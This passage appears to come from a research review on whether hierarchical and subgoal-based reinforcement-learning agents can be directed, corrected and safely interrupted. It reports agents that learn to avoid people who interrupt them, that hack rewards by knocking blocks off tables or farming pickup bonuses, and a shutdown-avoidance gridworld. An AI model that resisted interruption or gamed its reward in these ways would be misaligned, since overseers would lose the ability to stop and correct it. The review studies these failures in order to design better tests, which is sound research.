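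In one test, an agent had to cross four rooms with some icy squares. Ordinary squares gave a reward of 0, while icy ones gave a random reward between −15 and 15. Both average 0, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to avoid the ice. But the icy squares' rewards have a variance of $30^2/12 = 75$, which leads to large prediction errors. With the controllability term, the agent learned to avoid the ice. Jain and colleagues also report less variable returns, and better performance than ordinary options in three Atari games. In two of those games, their agent outperformed one that chose single actions without options. The Atari results measure how well the agent played, not how often it acted unsafely.

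This definition doesn't consider what people want. A trained DoorKey agent that breaks the vase in every episode gets the same return each time, so its predictions are accurate and its controllability is perfect. An agent that ignores every instruction in a predictable way is also perfectly controllable by this definition. An agent can even score lower for obeying. If it stops one step from the goal because a person told it to, it never gets the reward it predicted, and its prediction error is large unless it has learned to account for such orders.

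## Can people direct, correct and stop an agent through its subgoals?

People can direct an agent through its subgoals if its low level reliably pursues whatever subgoal it receives. Simulated robots pursue subgoals fairly reliably when they follow their own plans. There is much less evidence on what happens when a person changes the plan or stops the agent partway through it.

Suppose a DoorKey agent displays its current subgoal, "open the door". A person can see from this what the agent should be doing. They can replace the subgoal with "get the key", or forbid it so that the high level has to choose another. If the agent follows a list of subgoals, they can also reorder it. None of these changes requires more training.

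People can direct, correct and stop an agent through its subgoals only if it still uses them after training. The available subgoals also limit what people can ask for. If the subgoals are "get the key", "open the door" and "reach the goal", people can't use them to tell the agent to keep to the left-hand wall.

Changing the subgoal also has no effect if the low level ignores it, as the Atari agent described earlier sometimes did. Forbidding a subgoal doesn't necessarily prevent the event it describes. An agent that may no longer choose "get the yellow key" could still pick up that key on its way to the green one, unless the low level's reward discourages this.

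### Plans that a person can read

*Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent designed so that people could read and edit its plans. The agent controls a simulated robot arm that has to rearrange coloured blocks. It describes each situation with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the arm is holding the red block or the red block is close to the green one. A planner turns the task into a list of steps like "pick up red" and "put red near green". The agent's low level receives the facts that should be true after each step and earns a reward when they are.

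People can add steps to the agent's plan, reorder them, or do some themselves. For example, a robot arm needs eight steps to clear four blocks off a desk, because it has to pick up each block and then put it in a bin. If a person cleared two of the blocks, the robot would need only four steps.

After 2 million training steps, the hierarchical agent completed 90–100% of its attempts on each of eight tasks. A flat agent with the same kind of goal description completed 0–80%, depending on the task, and a flat agent with a distance-based reward completed 0–10%. These are averages over three seeds. The hierarchical agent had a planner and had practised the individual steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readable subgoals.

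The results suggest that the low level usually carried out the planner's instructions. The agent completed the eight-step task 90% of the time. If every step had to succeed the first time and all were equally difficult, the low level completed each step about 98.7% of the time, because $0.987^8 \approx 0.90$.

The flat agent's 80% came from a task that required moving two blocks apart. Prakash and colleagues noticed that it did this by knocking one block off the table, which meets the goal as stated. The hierarchical agent picked the block up and moved it gently, presumably because picking it up was a step in its plan. They don't report how often either behaviour occurred.

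The paper discusses human intervention but doesn't test it. Its method moves on to the next subgoal after a fixed number of steps, so if the arm drops a block, the displayed plan could show "put red in the bin" while the red block is still on the desk.

### Making the agent finish each subgoal

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed this rule in *Strict Subgoal Execution*. Their agent keeps pursuing a subgoal until it gets there or the episode runs out of time. If time runs out, the high level receives no reward for that choice, so it learns to choose subgoals that the low level can reach.

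The subgoals are positions on a map. A path planner divides each journey into waypoints, and the low level loses a point for every step before it reaches the next one. The planner also learns to avoid places where the robot gets stuck, by changing the distance $d$ between two waypoints to

$$\tilde d = d \times \max(1,\ c f) ,$$

where $f$ is the share of episodes visiting an area in which the robot failed there, and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 5$, the best value they tried, a failure rate of 10% has no effect and one of 40% doubles the distance. The planner then prefers a detour if it is less than twice as long.

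The method had higher success rates than seven other methods over nine simulated tasks with five seeds each. In one task, a four-legged robot had to collect two keys before going to its goal. It learned to do this with three high-level decisions, one for each key and one for the goal. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a fixed number of steps per subgoal, the agent failed to learn the task at all.

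An observer could easily follow three decisions, and a person would have much of what they need to direct the robot if the low level completes each one. But the strict rule mostly trains the high level to choose subgoals the low level can reach, and a person choosing them instead wouldn't have had that training. The low level is also trained to reach random and rarely visited places, so it might reach a person's subgoals too. The experiments measured whether the robot completed its own task, not how often it would reach a position that someone else picked.

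### Instructions about order and manner

People may also want to tell an agent how to do a task. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions about the order of subtasks and how to carry out each one.

In one task, a robot must move two apples and two eggs from a table to a sink. The person wants it to pick up a different type of item from the one it delivered last. The state records whether each item is on the table, in the robot's hand or in the sink, but not the order in which the items reached the sink.

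Suppose the sink contains one apple and one egg. If the robot delivered the egg last, the reward should favour an apple next:

$$\tilde r(s, \text{apple}) > \tilde r(s, \text{egg}) .$$

If it delivered the apple last, the reward should favour an egg:

$$\tilde r(s, \text{egg}) > \tilde r(s, \text{apple}) .$$

The state $s$ is the same in both cases, so no reward that depends only on the state and the action can satisfy both conditions. Qian and colleagues call such a reward a flat reward.

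Their alternative gives each level its own reward. The high level's reward is $\tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$, where $o^-$ is the previous subtask, $s$ is the state and $o$ is the next subtask. This reward can now favour a different item after "deliver apple" than after "deliver egg". The low level's reward is $\tilde r_L(s, o, a)$, which depends on the current subtask as well as the state and action. It can therefore penalise the robot for going near a stool while fetching an egg but not while fetching an apple.

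The language model GPT-4o writes each of these rewards as a short program, using a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code and the person's preferences. During training, the agent receives these rewards in addition to its usual rewards for the task and its subtasks.

Qian and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Task | Preferred order | Preferred manner |
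|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all the supplies on a grid | Finish one type of supply before starting the other | Avoid danger zones while carrying supplies |
| iTHOR | Move two apples and two eggs to a sink | Switch type after each delivery | Stay 1.5 metres from a stool on trips involving eggs |
| Kitchen | Make a salad | Chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce | None, because the low level was fixed |

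The experiment compared the hierarchical rewards with flat rewards, also written by GPT-4o, and with no added reward. All the agents had a high-level and a low-level policy, so the experiment tests which kind of reward better conveys a person's preferences, but not whether a hierarchical policy is easier to direct than a flat one.

### How many agents followed the preferences?

GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate reward programs for each method in each environment. Qian and colleagues discarded those with errors, trained agents on the rest, and scored only the agents that completed the task, but they included all five runs of the baseline with no added reward. The table shows the percentage of agents that followed each preference as well as possible.

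| Environment | Added reward | Order | Manner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue World | Flat | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Rescue World | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iTHOR | Flat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iTHOR | Hierarchical | 87.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | None | 0% | – | – |
| Kitchen | Flat | 10.0% | – | – |
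| Kitchen | Hierarchical | 92.9% | – | – |

The 69.2% in Rescue World must be 9 agents out of 13, because no other fraction with a denominator of 24 or less gives that figure. So 9 of the 24 hierarchical rewards, or about 38%, produced an agent that completed the task and followed both preferences. Discarding the failures is reasonable in practice, since a designer can easily see whether an agent finishes its task. Discarding them also doesn't explain the advantage of hierarchical rewards, since those led to completed tasks more often than flat ones did.

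But the filter may have kept some flat rewards that had little effect. One flat reward printed in the paper is meant to give a bonus when the robot picks up the same type of supply as last time. GPT-4o had no record of the last delivery, so it set the previous type to −1. No supply has that value, so the robot never receives the bonus, and this part of the reward can't interfere with the task or affect the order.

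Another printed example, for iTHOR, has the opposite problem. At the start of the task, it gives the agent 5 points for any attempt to pick something up or put something down, whatever the result. Eight attempts earn 40 points, as much as the task's own reward for delivering all four items. The agent can collect points by repeating these attempts, just as it can by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again.

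Qian and colleagues also showed videos of agents in Rescue World and the kitchen to people recruited online. They excluded people who failed attention checks, which left 30 participants, 15 for each environment. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the written preferences.

| Preference | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
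| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Hierarchical rewards improved the order of the subtasks much more clearly than they improved safety. Flat and hierarchical rewards received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. The state already includes whether the robot is carrying something, so a flat reward can penalise the robot for entering a danger zone with supplies.

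The participants judged finished agents and didn't direct them. With this method, changing the order requires a new reward and another round of training.

### Would adding the history to the state be enough?

The flat reward may have failed only because its input left out the last delivery. If the designer adds it to the state, a flat reward can favour an apple after an egg and an egg after an apple.

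This reply is right for instructions about order. Qian and colleagues define the state of their high-level model as the previous subtask together with the environment's state, so their high-level reward is an ordinary reward on a larger state. A reward machine can give a flat policy the same kind of memory. The instructions to GPT-4o also prohibited rewards that store information between steps, which would have been another way to remember the last delivery. A record of one previous subtask isn't always enough, since a rule about the last three deliveries, for example, may need a longer memory.

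A flat reward could produce the right behaviour in iTHOR without any memory if it required a fixed order of apple, egg, apple, egg. The robot could then tell which item comes next from the contents of the sink. But this order is stricter than the person asked for, and it can fail in new situations. If an egg is already in the sink at the start, the robot might deliver an apple and then, seeing one of each, deliver another apple.

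The kitchen shows a different advantage of naming subtasks. Its state records which ingredients the agent has chopped, so a flat reward can express the preferred order. When experts wrote the rewards, both kinds worked perfectly. When GPT-4o wrote them, only 1 of the 10 agents that completed the task with a flat reward followed the order, compared with 13 of 14 with hierarchical rewards. The code for a flat reward has to detect from grid coordinates whether the agent is chopping an onion, whereas the code for a hierarchical one can check for "chop onion". Adding more history to the state wouldn't make the chopping easier to detect.

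Instructions that depend on the current subtask are harder to express using history. Before the robot picks up an egg, neither the current state nor the history shows that it is going to get one. The experts' flat reward therefore kept the robot away from the stool on every trip, which scored perfectly but restricted the robot more than the person wanted. A designer could include the robot's target item in the state, but that would amount to giving the robot a subgoal.

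### Learning when a person takes over

A person can also correct an agent by briefly taking control. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) use such corrections to train a two-level policy in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. In ordinary learning from demonstrations, an expert must show the agent how to handle every kind of situation, including those it already handles well. In learning from interventions, the expert watches and takes over only when the agent seems about to do something unsafe.

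People take time to react, which makes the recorded data misleading. Suppose a car starts drifting towards a kerb at step 95 and the expert grabs the wheel at step 100. If the agent learns only from the steps after the takeover, it gets no correction for the five steps in which the mistake began. Bi and colleagues therefore also apply the expert's correction to steps before the takeover.

The policy also has two levels, one that predicts a future subgoal and another that chooses actions to reach it. This split encourages the agent to learn where the expert was heading as well as how the expert moved at that moment, and it makes learning less sensitive to the delay.

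The method reportedly trains faster and performs better in the end than typical learning from demonstrations. The two methods differ in their data as well as in their use of subgoals, so this comparison doesn't show how much the subgoals contributed. It also measures how well the agent learns from corrections, and an agent could learn well from them but still be slow to respond when a person tells it to stop.

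### Stopping an agent halfway through a subgoal

If people can step in only when an option ends, an agent told to stop might keep looking for the key for another 60 steps. The designer therefore needs a way to end an option at any step, such as a "stand still" policy that a person can switch to immediately.

Stopping at once isn't always safe, though. A designer might check that a kitchen robot is safe before it picks up a pan of hot oil and after it puts the pan down, but a person can interrupt it at any point in between. The robot may need to put the pan down before it stops.

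Restarting an agent after an interruption can also be difficult, because the high level has to choose an option in a state where it doesn't usually make decisions. A low level trained to open the door only from the square where the agent picks up the key may fail when it starts from halfway across the room.

Stopping an agent can also change what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. Going outside therefore yields less reward on average than staying in. Because the robot treats the interruptions as part of the task, it learns to stay inside, which nobody wanted.

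Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy. They note that this resembles the options framework. If $I(s)$ indicates whether someone has asked for an interruption in state $s$, the robot acts according to

$$\theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta\, I(s)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid s) ,$$

where $\pi$ is its normal policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it follows when interrupted, and $\theta$ is the probability that it obeys the request. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

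Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning updates its estimates by assuming the agent will take the best action next, even if a person forces it to do something else. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including forced ones, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa update with an action from its normal policy instead of the forced one.

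The guarantee applies only in the long run. The agent must keep exploring every action in every state, so $\theta$ has to start below 1 and rise gradually. In one version of the proof, $\theta$ can be $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state. After 100 visits, the agent would still ignore one request in ten, and after 10,000 visits, one in a hundred. This is a serious drawback if people need the stop button to prevent an accident.

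The paper contains no experiments. It assumes that the designer has written a correct reward, and its proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to tasks with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. It leaves open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible, citing the paper that introduced REINFORCE as an example. PPO is also a policy-search method. When a person stops a REINFORCE agent before it reaches the goal, the lost reward lowers the return of the actions that led up to the interruption, much as it did for the warehouse robot.

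### Interruptions in a hierarchical agent

The proof for Q-learning covers agents that choose single actions, where an interruption changes the next action but not the result of the previous one. An option can last many steps, so interrupting one partway can change its result. Whether a hierarchical agent learns to avoid interruptions then depends on how the designer records them.

In the earlier DoorKey example, "get the key" takes 6 steps and has a value of 0.822, and "open the door" then has a value of 0.873. Suppose a person stops the agent after 3 steps and holds it until time runs out. If the record of the option includes the waiting time, the agent learns that "get the key" led to a return of 0. If this happens in half of all attempts, the option's estimated value falls to about 0.41, and a high-level policy that has another way to reach the goal may start to choose that instead.

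Now suppose the record ends when the person steps in. The best option from that square is still "get the key", with 3 steps to go and a value of $0.99^3 \times 0.873 = 0.847$. The update discounts this by the 3 steps already taken, giving $0.99^3 \times 0.847 = 0.822$. The estimate doesn't change, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid the interruption. The proof for Q-learning uses the same reasoning, but here the high level needs good value estimates for squares in the middle of an option, where it rarely makes decisions.

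Strict Subgoal Execution would need an exception for interruptions. It normally treats any subgoal the robot doesn't reach as a failure and gives no reward for it. If people often stopped the robot on its way to one part of the map during training, the high-level policy would learn to avoid choosing subgoals there.

Even if an agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, people may not be able to change its aims safely. Armstrong's (2016) *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* defines interruptibility as safe policy change and corrigibility as safe value change. Telling an agent to stand still for a minute changes only its policy for that minute, but rewriting the reward that its high level maximises changes its values.

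Bi and colleagues come closest to testing interruption experimentally in agents with subgoals, because an expert takes control from their hierarchical policy during training. However, they report results on learning speed and performance. Qian, Hwang, Prakash and their colleagues let their agents carry out subgoals without human interruptions, so their results don't show whether the agents would stop promptly, resume the task properly afterwards, or learn to avoid the person with the stop button.

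## What would a fair comparison measure?

A fair comparison would give every agent the same help and count disobedient and unsafe behaviour separately from success. None of the studies described so far does this for all four combinations of policy (flat or hierarchical) and reward (with or without a subgoal bonus). DoorKey takes little enough compute to make that experiment practical, but it needs a few additions first, because the standard benchmarks measure only part of what people mean by control.

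### What the standard benchmarks record

Experimenters who use MiniGrid usually report how often an agent succeeds and how many steps it takes to learn. The library is still in use. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* tested agents on its DoorKey task in 2026, and EnvPool, which runs many copies of an environment at once, supports 81 MiniGrid tasks and 96 from *BabyAI* (2018). In the *BabyAI* tasks, a MiniGrid agent receives an instruction and earns a reward only if it meets the instruction's success criterion in time. A success rate on these tasks doesn't record what else the agent did on the way.

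In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built small grids in which the agent learns from a visible reward while the experimenters compute a performance score that the agent never sees. In one grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, and a box blocks the direct route. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for the two ways past the box. Pushing it into a corner, where it stays stuck, earns a visible reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. Pushing it sideways takes two more steps and earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises the visible reward will therefore trap the box to gain 2 points.

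The hidden score combines success and safety. An agent that stands still for the maximum of 100 steps scores −100, far below one that traps the box, so an agent can't get the best score by doing nothing. But a low score could mean the agent was unsafe or just slow.

A high score can mislead too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) presented the grids to language models as text. One grid tests whether an agent tries to avoid a shutdown, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score of 41 on it. In its written reasoning, the model misidentified the shutdown square as an item to collect.

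Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, use simulated robots that move around hazards. After every action, Safety-Gymnasium returns the reward and the cost as separate numbers, so nobody has to infer unsafe actions from a low score. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) gives the reward for its version of the goal tasks as

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t + [\,d_t < r_{\text{goal}}\,] ,$$

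where $d_t$ is the robot's distance from the goal after step $t$, and the bracket equals 1 when the robot gets within $r_{\text{goal}}$ of it. The robot earns something for every bit of progress, so the reward isn't sparse unless the experimenter removes $d_{t-1} - d_t$.

Both benchmarks still appear in new work. *CSPO* (2026) uses nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and *SHAPO* (2026) uses two from the original Safety Gym. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds some Safety-Gymnasium tasks to run faster and adds new ones. It tests eight algorithms, none hierarchical, on 24 versions of the tasks with a cost limit of 25. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed below the limit on 96% of the versions but earned the most reward of any safe algorithm on only two. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, came first on eight but was safe on only 71%.

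*SteinGate* (2026) reports that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed above the limit for long periods on Safety-Gymnasium. The same method can therefore look safe in one study and unsafe in another, perhaps because of differences in the tasks, the tuning, or whether researchers evaluated the agent during training or only the finished policy.

Household simulators are better suited to testing instructions. Qian and colleagues used one in 2026 for their task with apples and eggs, but they had to check the order and manner themselves, because the final contents of the sink don't show how the items got there.

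### How a comparison can favour one side

The most common problem in the studies above is that only one of the agents being compared receives the designer's knowledge. If the hierarchical agent gets a signal that it holds the key, the flat agent should get that signal too. Otherwise the experiment measures the value of the signal.

Experimenters also leave some of the training out of the count. Suppose a hierarchical agent practises its sub-policies for 5 million steps and then learns each new task in 0.5 million, while a flat agent needs 3 million steps per task. A learning curve that starts after the practice makes the hierarchical agent look six times faster. With the practice included, it needs 5.5 million steps for one task, compared with 3 million for the flat agent. Their totals are equal after two tasks, and the hierarchical agent's is lower from the third. The comparison should also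 count language model calls and running time. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, advises reporting several such measures, because a method can use fewer environment steps and still take longer to train.

Tuning can change which method ranks higher. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping parameter $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1. This change alone raised the rewards of three PPO-based methods, which had ranged from 25 to 34, to about 81 and put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. An experimenter who tunes a new method carefully but runs the baseline with default settings could produce a gap this large by accident.

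With few seeds, luck can have the same effect. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on eight tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrows with more runs. It extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Most of the subgoal studies described above used three to five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence that a result is reliable.

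In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that a reliable comparison of median scores takes 50 to 100 runs, and that one published ranking was probably reversed. They also warn against comparing one agent's best score during training with another's final score. For one pair of algorithms, this difference in reporting was larger than the real difference in performance.

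Finally, some averages leave out failures. Leike and colleagues report that they trained each agent with 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter because one of their algorithms was unstable. A designer who trains only one agent can't drop bad runs this way. Qian and colleagues scored only the agents that completed the task.

### Eight agents in one grid

The experiment proposed here uses 8×8 DoorKey with three changes.

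The experimenter adds one lava square to the first room and keeps only layouts where avoiding it takes at least two extra steps. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that lava in MiniGrid normally ends the episode with a reward of zero. The agent would then have a strong reason to avoid the lava, and could enter it only once per episode. In this experiment the agent should survive and carry on, so the experimenter can use the "No Death" wrapper listed in Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation*, and should check that lava carries no penalty. As with the vase, the task's reward then slightly favours the shorter route, across the lava. If an agent avoids the lava anyway, something other than the task's reward must be the cause.

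The first room also contains a blue square. In half of the episodes, the mission text tells the agent to visit it before opening the door, and the green square then gives a reward only if the agent has done so. Every agent therefore has the same reason to follow the instruction. The last change is that the green square appears at a random place in the second room.

All the agents see the usual 7×7 patch, their direction and the mission text. They also receive three facts: whether they hold the key, whether the door is open, and whether they have visited the blue square. They differ in the following ways:

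- **Policy.** A flat policy chooses moves directly. In a hierarchical policy, the high level chooses among "get the key", "visit the blue square", "open the door" and "reach the green square". The low level receives this choice as an input and moves until it gets there or 50 steps have passed.
- **Subgoal reward.** Half of the agents learn from the task's reward alone, at both levels if they have two. The others also earn 0.1 the first time in an episode that they complete each intermediate step the mission requires. They have to complete these steps anyway, so the bonus gives them little reason for a detour.
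- **Algorithm.** Half of the agents learn with REINFORCE and half with PPO.

This makes eight conditions. The flat and hierarchical versions can't receive exactly the same bonus, because the low level should earn it only for the subgoal that the high level chose. If it earned the bonus for any useful step, the bonus would not train it to follow that choice.

Each condition gets 50 runs of 10 million steps with no earlier training, for a total of 400 runs and 4 billion steps. To tune fairly, the experimenter tries 20 settings per condition with three separate seeds each, which adds 4.8 billion steps. At 100,000 steps per second, the whole experiment would take about a day of simulation. The experimenter chooses settings by task success alone, because choosing them by lava entries would make it unclear whether safer behaviour comes from the subgoals or from the tuning.

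### One measure for each kind of control

After training, the experimenter freezes each agent and tests it on 1,000 new layouts.

| Sense of controllability | Measure |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal it is given | Share of episodes in which it reaches the green square |
| Follows instructions | Share of instructed episodes in which it opens the door before visiting the blue square |
| Avoids forbidden actions | Lava entries per 1,000 steps, during training and afterwards |
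| Changes course when told | Extra steps, beyond the shortest route, before it obeys a changed subgoal |

For the last test, the experimenter waits until an agent without the blue-square instruction is carrying the key towards the door. The experimenter then changes the hierarchical agent's subgoal to "visit the blue square", or adds the instruction to the flat agent's mission text. Both agents were trained with these inputs, but the inputs never changed during a training episode. An agent that doesn't reach the blue square within 100 steps counts as disobedient and stays in the results.

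A fair comparison should count lava entries separately in training and testing. In one grid by Leike and colleagues, both algorithms learned to reach the goal on an island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Some test layouts should also place lava where it never appeared in training. When Leike and colleagues moved the only safe crossing of a lava lake by one square, their trained agents scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average, and some ran straight into the lava.

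The rate per 1,000 steps can also mislead. An agent that enters the lava once on an 18-step route has a rate of 56, while one that wanders for 640 steps and enters it ten times has a rate of 16. The experimenter should report both the rate and the number of entries per episode.

### Testing the low level on its own

A hierarchical agent can finish the task even if its low level ignores every subgoal. DoorKey's stages have a forced order, so a low level that has learned to do whatever comes next will fetch the key, open the door and reach the green square whatever the high level chooses. If an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes without the extra instruction, its low level may be completing each of three subgoals about 97% of the time or ignoring them all, and people could direct the agent only in the first case.

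To test whether subgoals control the agent, the experimenter bypasses the high-level policy and assigns them directly. The agent starts from random positions, receives each possible subgoal in turn and has 50 steps to reach it. The most useful trials assign a subgoal that conflicts with what the agent usually does. For example, an agent standing next to the key receives the subgoal "visit the blue square". If it picks up the key and heads for the door instead, the subgoal isn't influencing its behavior.

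The test also helps explain failures. An agent that reaches 97% of the subgoals it receives but rarely finishes the task has a high-level policy that chooses subgoals badly, and a person could choose them instead.

### Comparing agents that succeed equally often

An agent that stays still never enters lava or opens the door too early, so it scores perfectly on two of the four measures. The experimenter should compare agents at the same level of task success so that a motionless agent doesn't look safe.

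One way is to test each agent every 100,000 steps and save it when its success rate has stayed at 90% or more for three tests in a row. Bista recommends a sustained threshold of this kind because a single good result may be a fluke. The threshold also excludes idle agents, since they never reach it. The saved agents can then be compared on lava entries, violations and obedience in new layouts.

But comparing only the agents that qualify again leaves out the failures. Suppose 45 of the 50 agents in one condition qualify and 9 of those avoid the lava, while in another condition only 10 of 50 qualify and 8 of those avoid it. Among the agents that qualify, the second condition looks four times as safe (80% against 20%). Among all the agents trained, 18% in the first condition and 16% in the second are both competent and safe. The experimenter needs to report both pairs of figures, because a designer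 cares about the chance of getting a usable agent.

Confidence intervals show how far to trust such differences. If 4 out of 5 runs qualify, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 38% to 96%. If 40 out of 50 qualify, it narrows to 67% to 89%.

For measures such as lava entries, the experimenter can pair the runs. Run $i$ uses the same sequence of layouts in every condition, and

$$D_i = X_i^A - X_i^B$$

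is the difference between conditions $A$ and $B$ in that run. A computer draws 50 of these differences at random, with repeats allowed, and takes their average. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. This method is called the bootstrap.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising performance by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and so resists outliers. It is a poor choice for measuring safety. If 10 of 50 agents enter the lava in every episode and the rest never do, the interquartile mean of lava entries is zero. The ordinary mean and a plot of all 50 runs are more informative here.

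### Which results would credit the hierarchy?

The table shows four possible outcomes under one of the two algorithms. The figures are invented success rates.

| Credit goes to | Flat, no subgoal reward | Flat, subgoal reward | Hierarchical, no subgoal reward | Hierarchical, subgoal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| The hierarchy | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| The combination | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
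| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A study that tests only the plain flat agent and the full hierarchical one would get 5% and 90% in each of the first three rows, so its results can't distinguish those rows. If all four agents reached 90%, neither the hierarchy nor the reward helped, unless some agents got there much sooner. If a pattern appears with REINFORCE but not with PPO, the subgoals may only be making up for REINFORCE's inability to learn from failed episodes.

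The same reading applies to each measure of control, using agents that succeed equally often. If hierarchical agents turned back to the blue square sooner than flat agents with the same kind of reward, the hierarchy would explain the better obedience. If both flat and hierarchical agents turned back sooner when they had earned subgoal rewards, the reward would explain it. If the hierarchy had an advantage only on the learning curve, better exploration could be the cause, so the comparison would also need a flat agent trained on the hierarchical agent's experience.

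Every competent agent may well cross the lava, which is the "neither" pattern, because no reward in the experiment discourages it. If so, the experimenter could repeat all eight conditions with the same cost limit on lava to see whether subgoals help agents succeed within the limit, as they did for the robots studied by Angulo and colleagues.

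## Do the results carry over to language-model agents?

The faster learning seems to carry over. Language-model agents get better at long tasks when training gives them credit for intermediate steps. But the studies behind this finding measured little besides task performance. Better evidence about unintended behaviour comes from MONA, a method that evaluates each step for a reason other than faster learning.

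A language-model agent acts by writing text. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, it writes a command such as "open the fridge", reads what happened, and writes the next command. After dozens of steps, it receives a sparse reward of 1 if it has completed the task and 0 otherwise.

### GRPO compares attempts at the same task

Developers often train such agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Like REINFORCE, it makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

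$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)} .$$

GRPO then makes a clipped update like PPO's, but it doesn't need PPO's value network, which is typically as large as the language model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

Suppose one of five attempts in a group succeeds. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the success has an advantage of 2 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. The failures therefore contribute to the policy update, unlike in plain REINFORCE, but only if another attempt in the group did better. If all five fail, every advantage is zero. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 60% of groups of ten.

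GRPO also gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent heats the right mug and then puts it in the wrong place, GRPO discourages the heating along with the mistake. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, and then failed. Among actions that the agent repeated in the same situation across attempts, GRPO at its worst gave over 40% a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another.

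### Rewarding steps as well as outcomes

The usual alternative to a final-outcome reward is a process reward model, a network that scores each step. Training one usually requires people to label many steps, and the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. BEACON, a method from Wang and colleagues, avoids these problems by detecting milestones from changes in the environment, much as a DoorKey designer would test for "holding the key".

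When the agent reaches a milestone at step $t_k$, every step $t$ since the previous milestone receives the reward $R_{\text{ms}} \times 0.95^{\,t_k - t}$. If the agent picks up the mug at step 6, that step receives the full reward and step 1 receives 77% of it, even if the agent fails later. BEACON compares this reward only with the rewards from other attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

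The table shows success rates on the longest ALFWorld tasks for two sizes of model.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.4% | 68.8% |
| GRPO | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| GiGPO | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| BEACON | 92.9% | 90.0% |

GiGPO compares the actions taken in the same situation across different attempts, without using milestones. With the smaller model, it achieved about two thirds of BEACON's improvement over GRPO, so much of the improvement came from assigning credit to individual steps, which doesn't require subgoals. BEACON's agent also has a flat policy, which fits the earlier finding that subgoal rewards can help without a hierarchy.

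Larger models may need such rewards less. BEACON beat GRPO by 39 percentage points with the smaller model and by 25 with the larger one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a study in which smaller models benefited from rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned faster with simpler, frequent rewards.

A designer may not be able to list the milestones. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers them by comparing the agent's successful and failed attempts, and it also looks for recurring traps in the failures.

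### Splitting one reward among several subtasks

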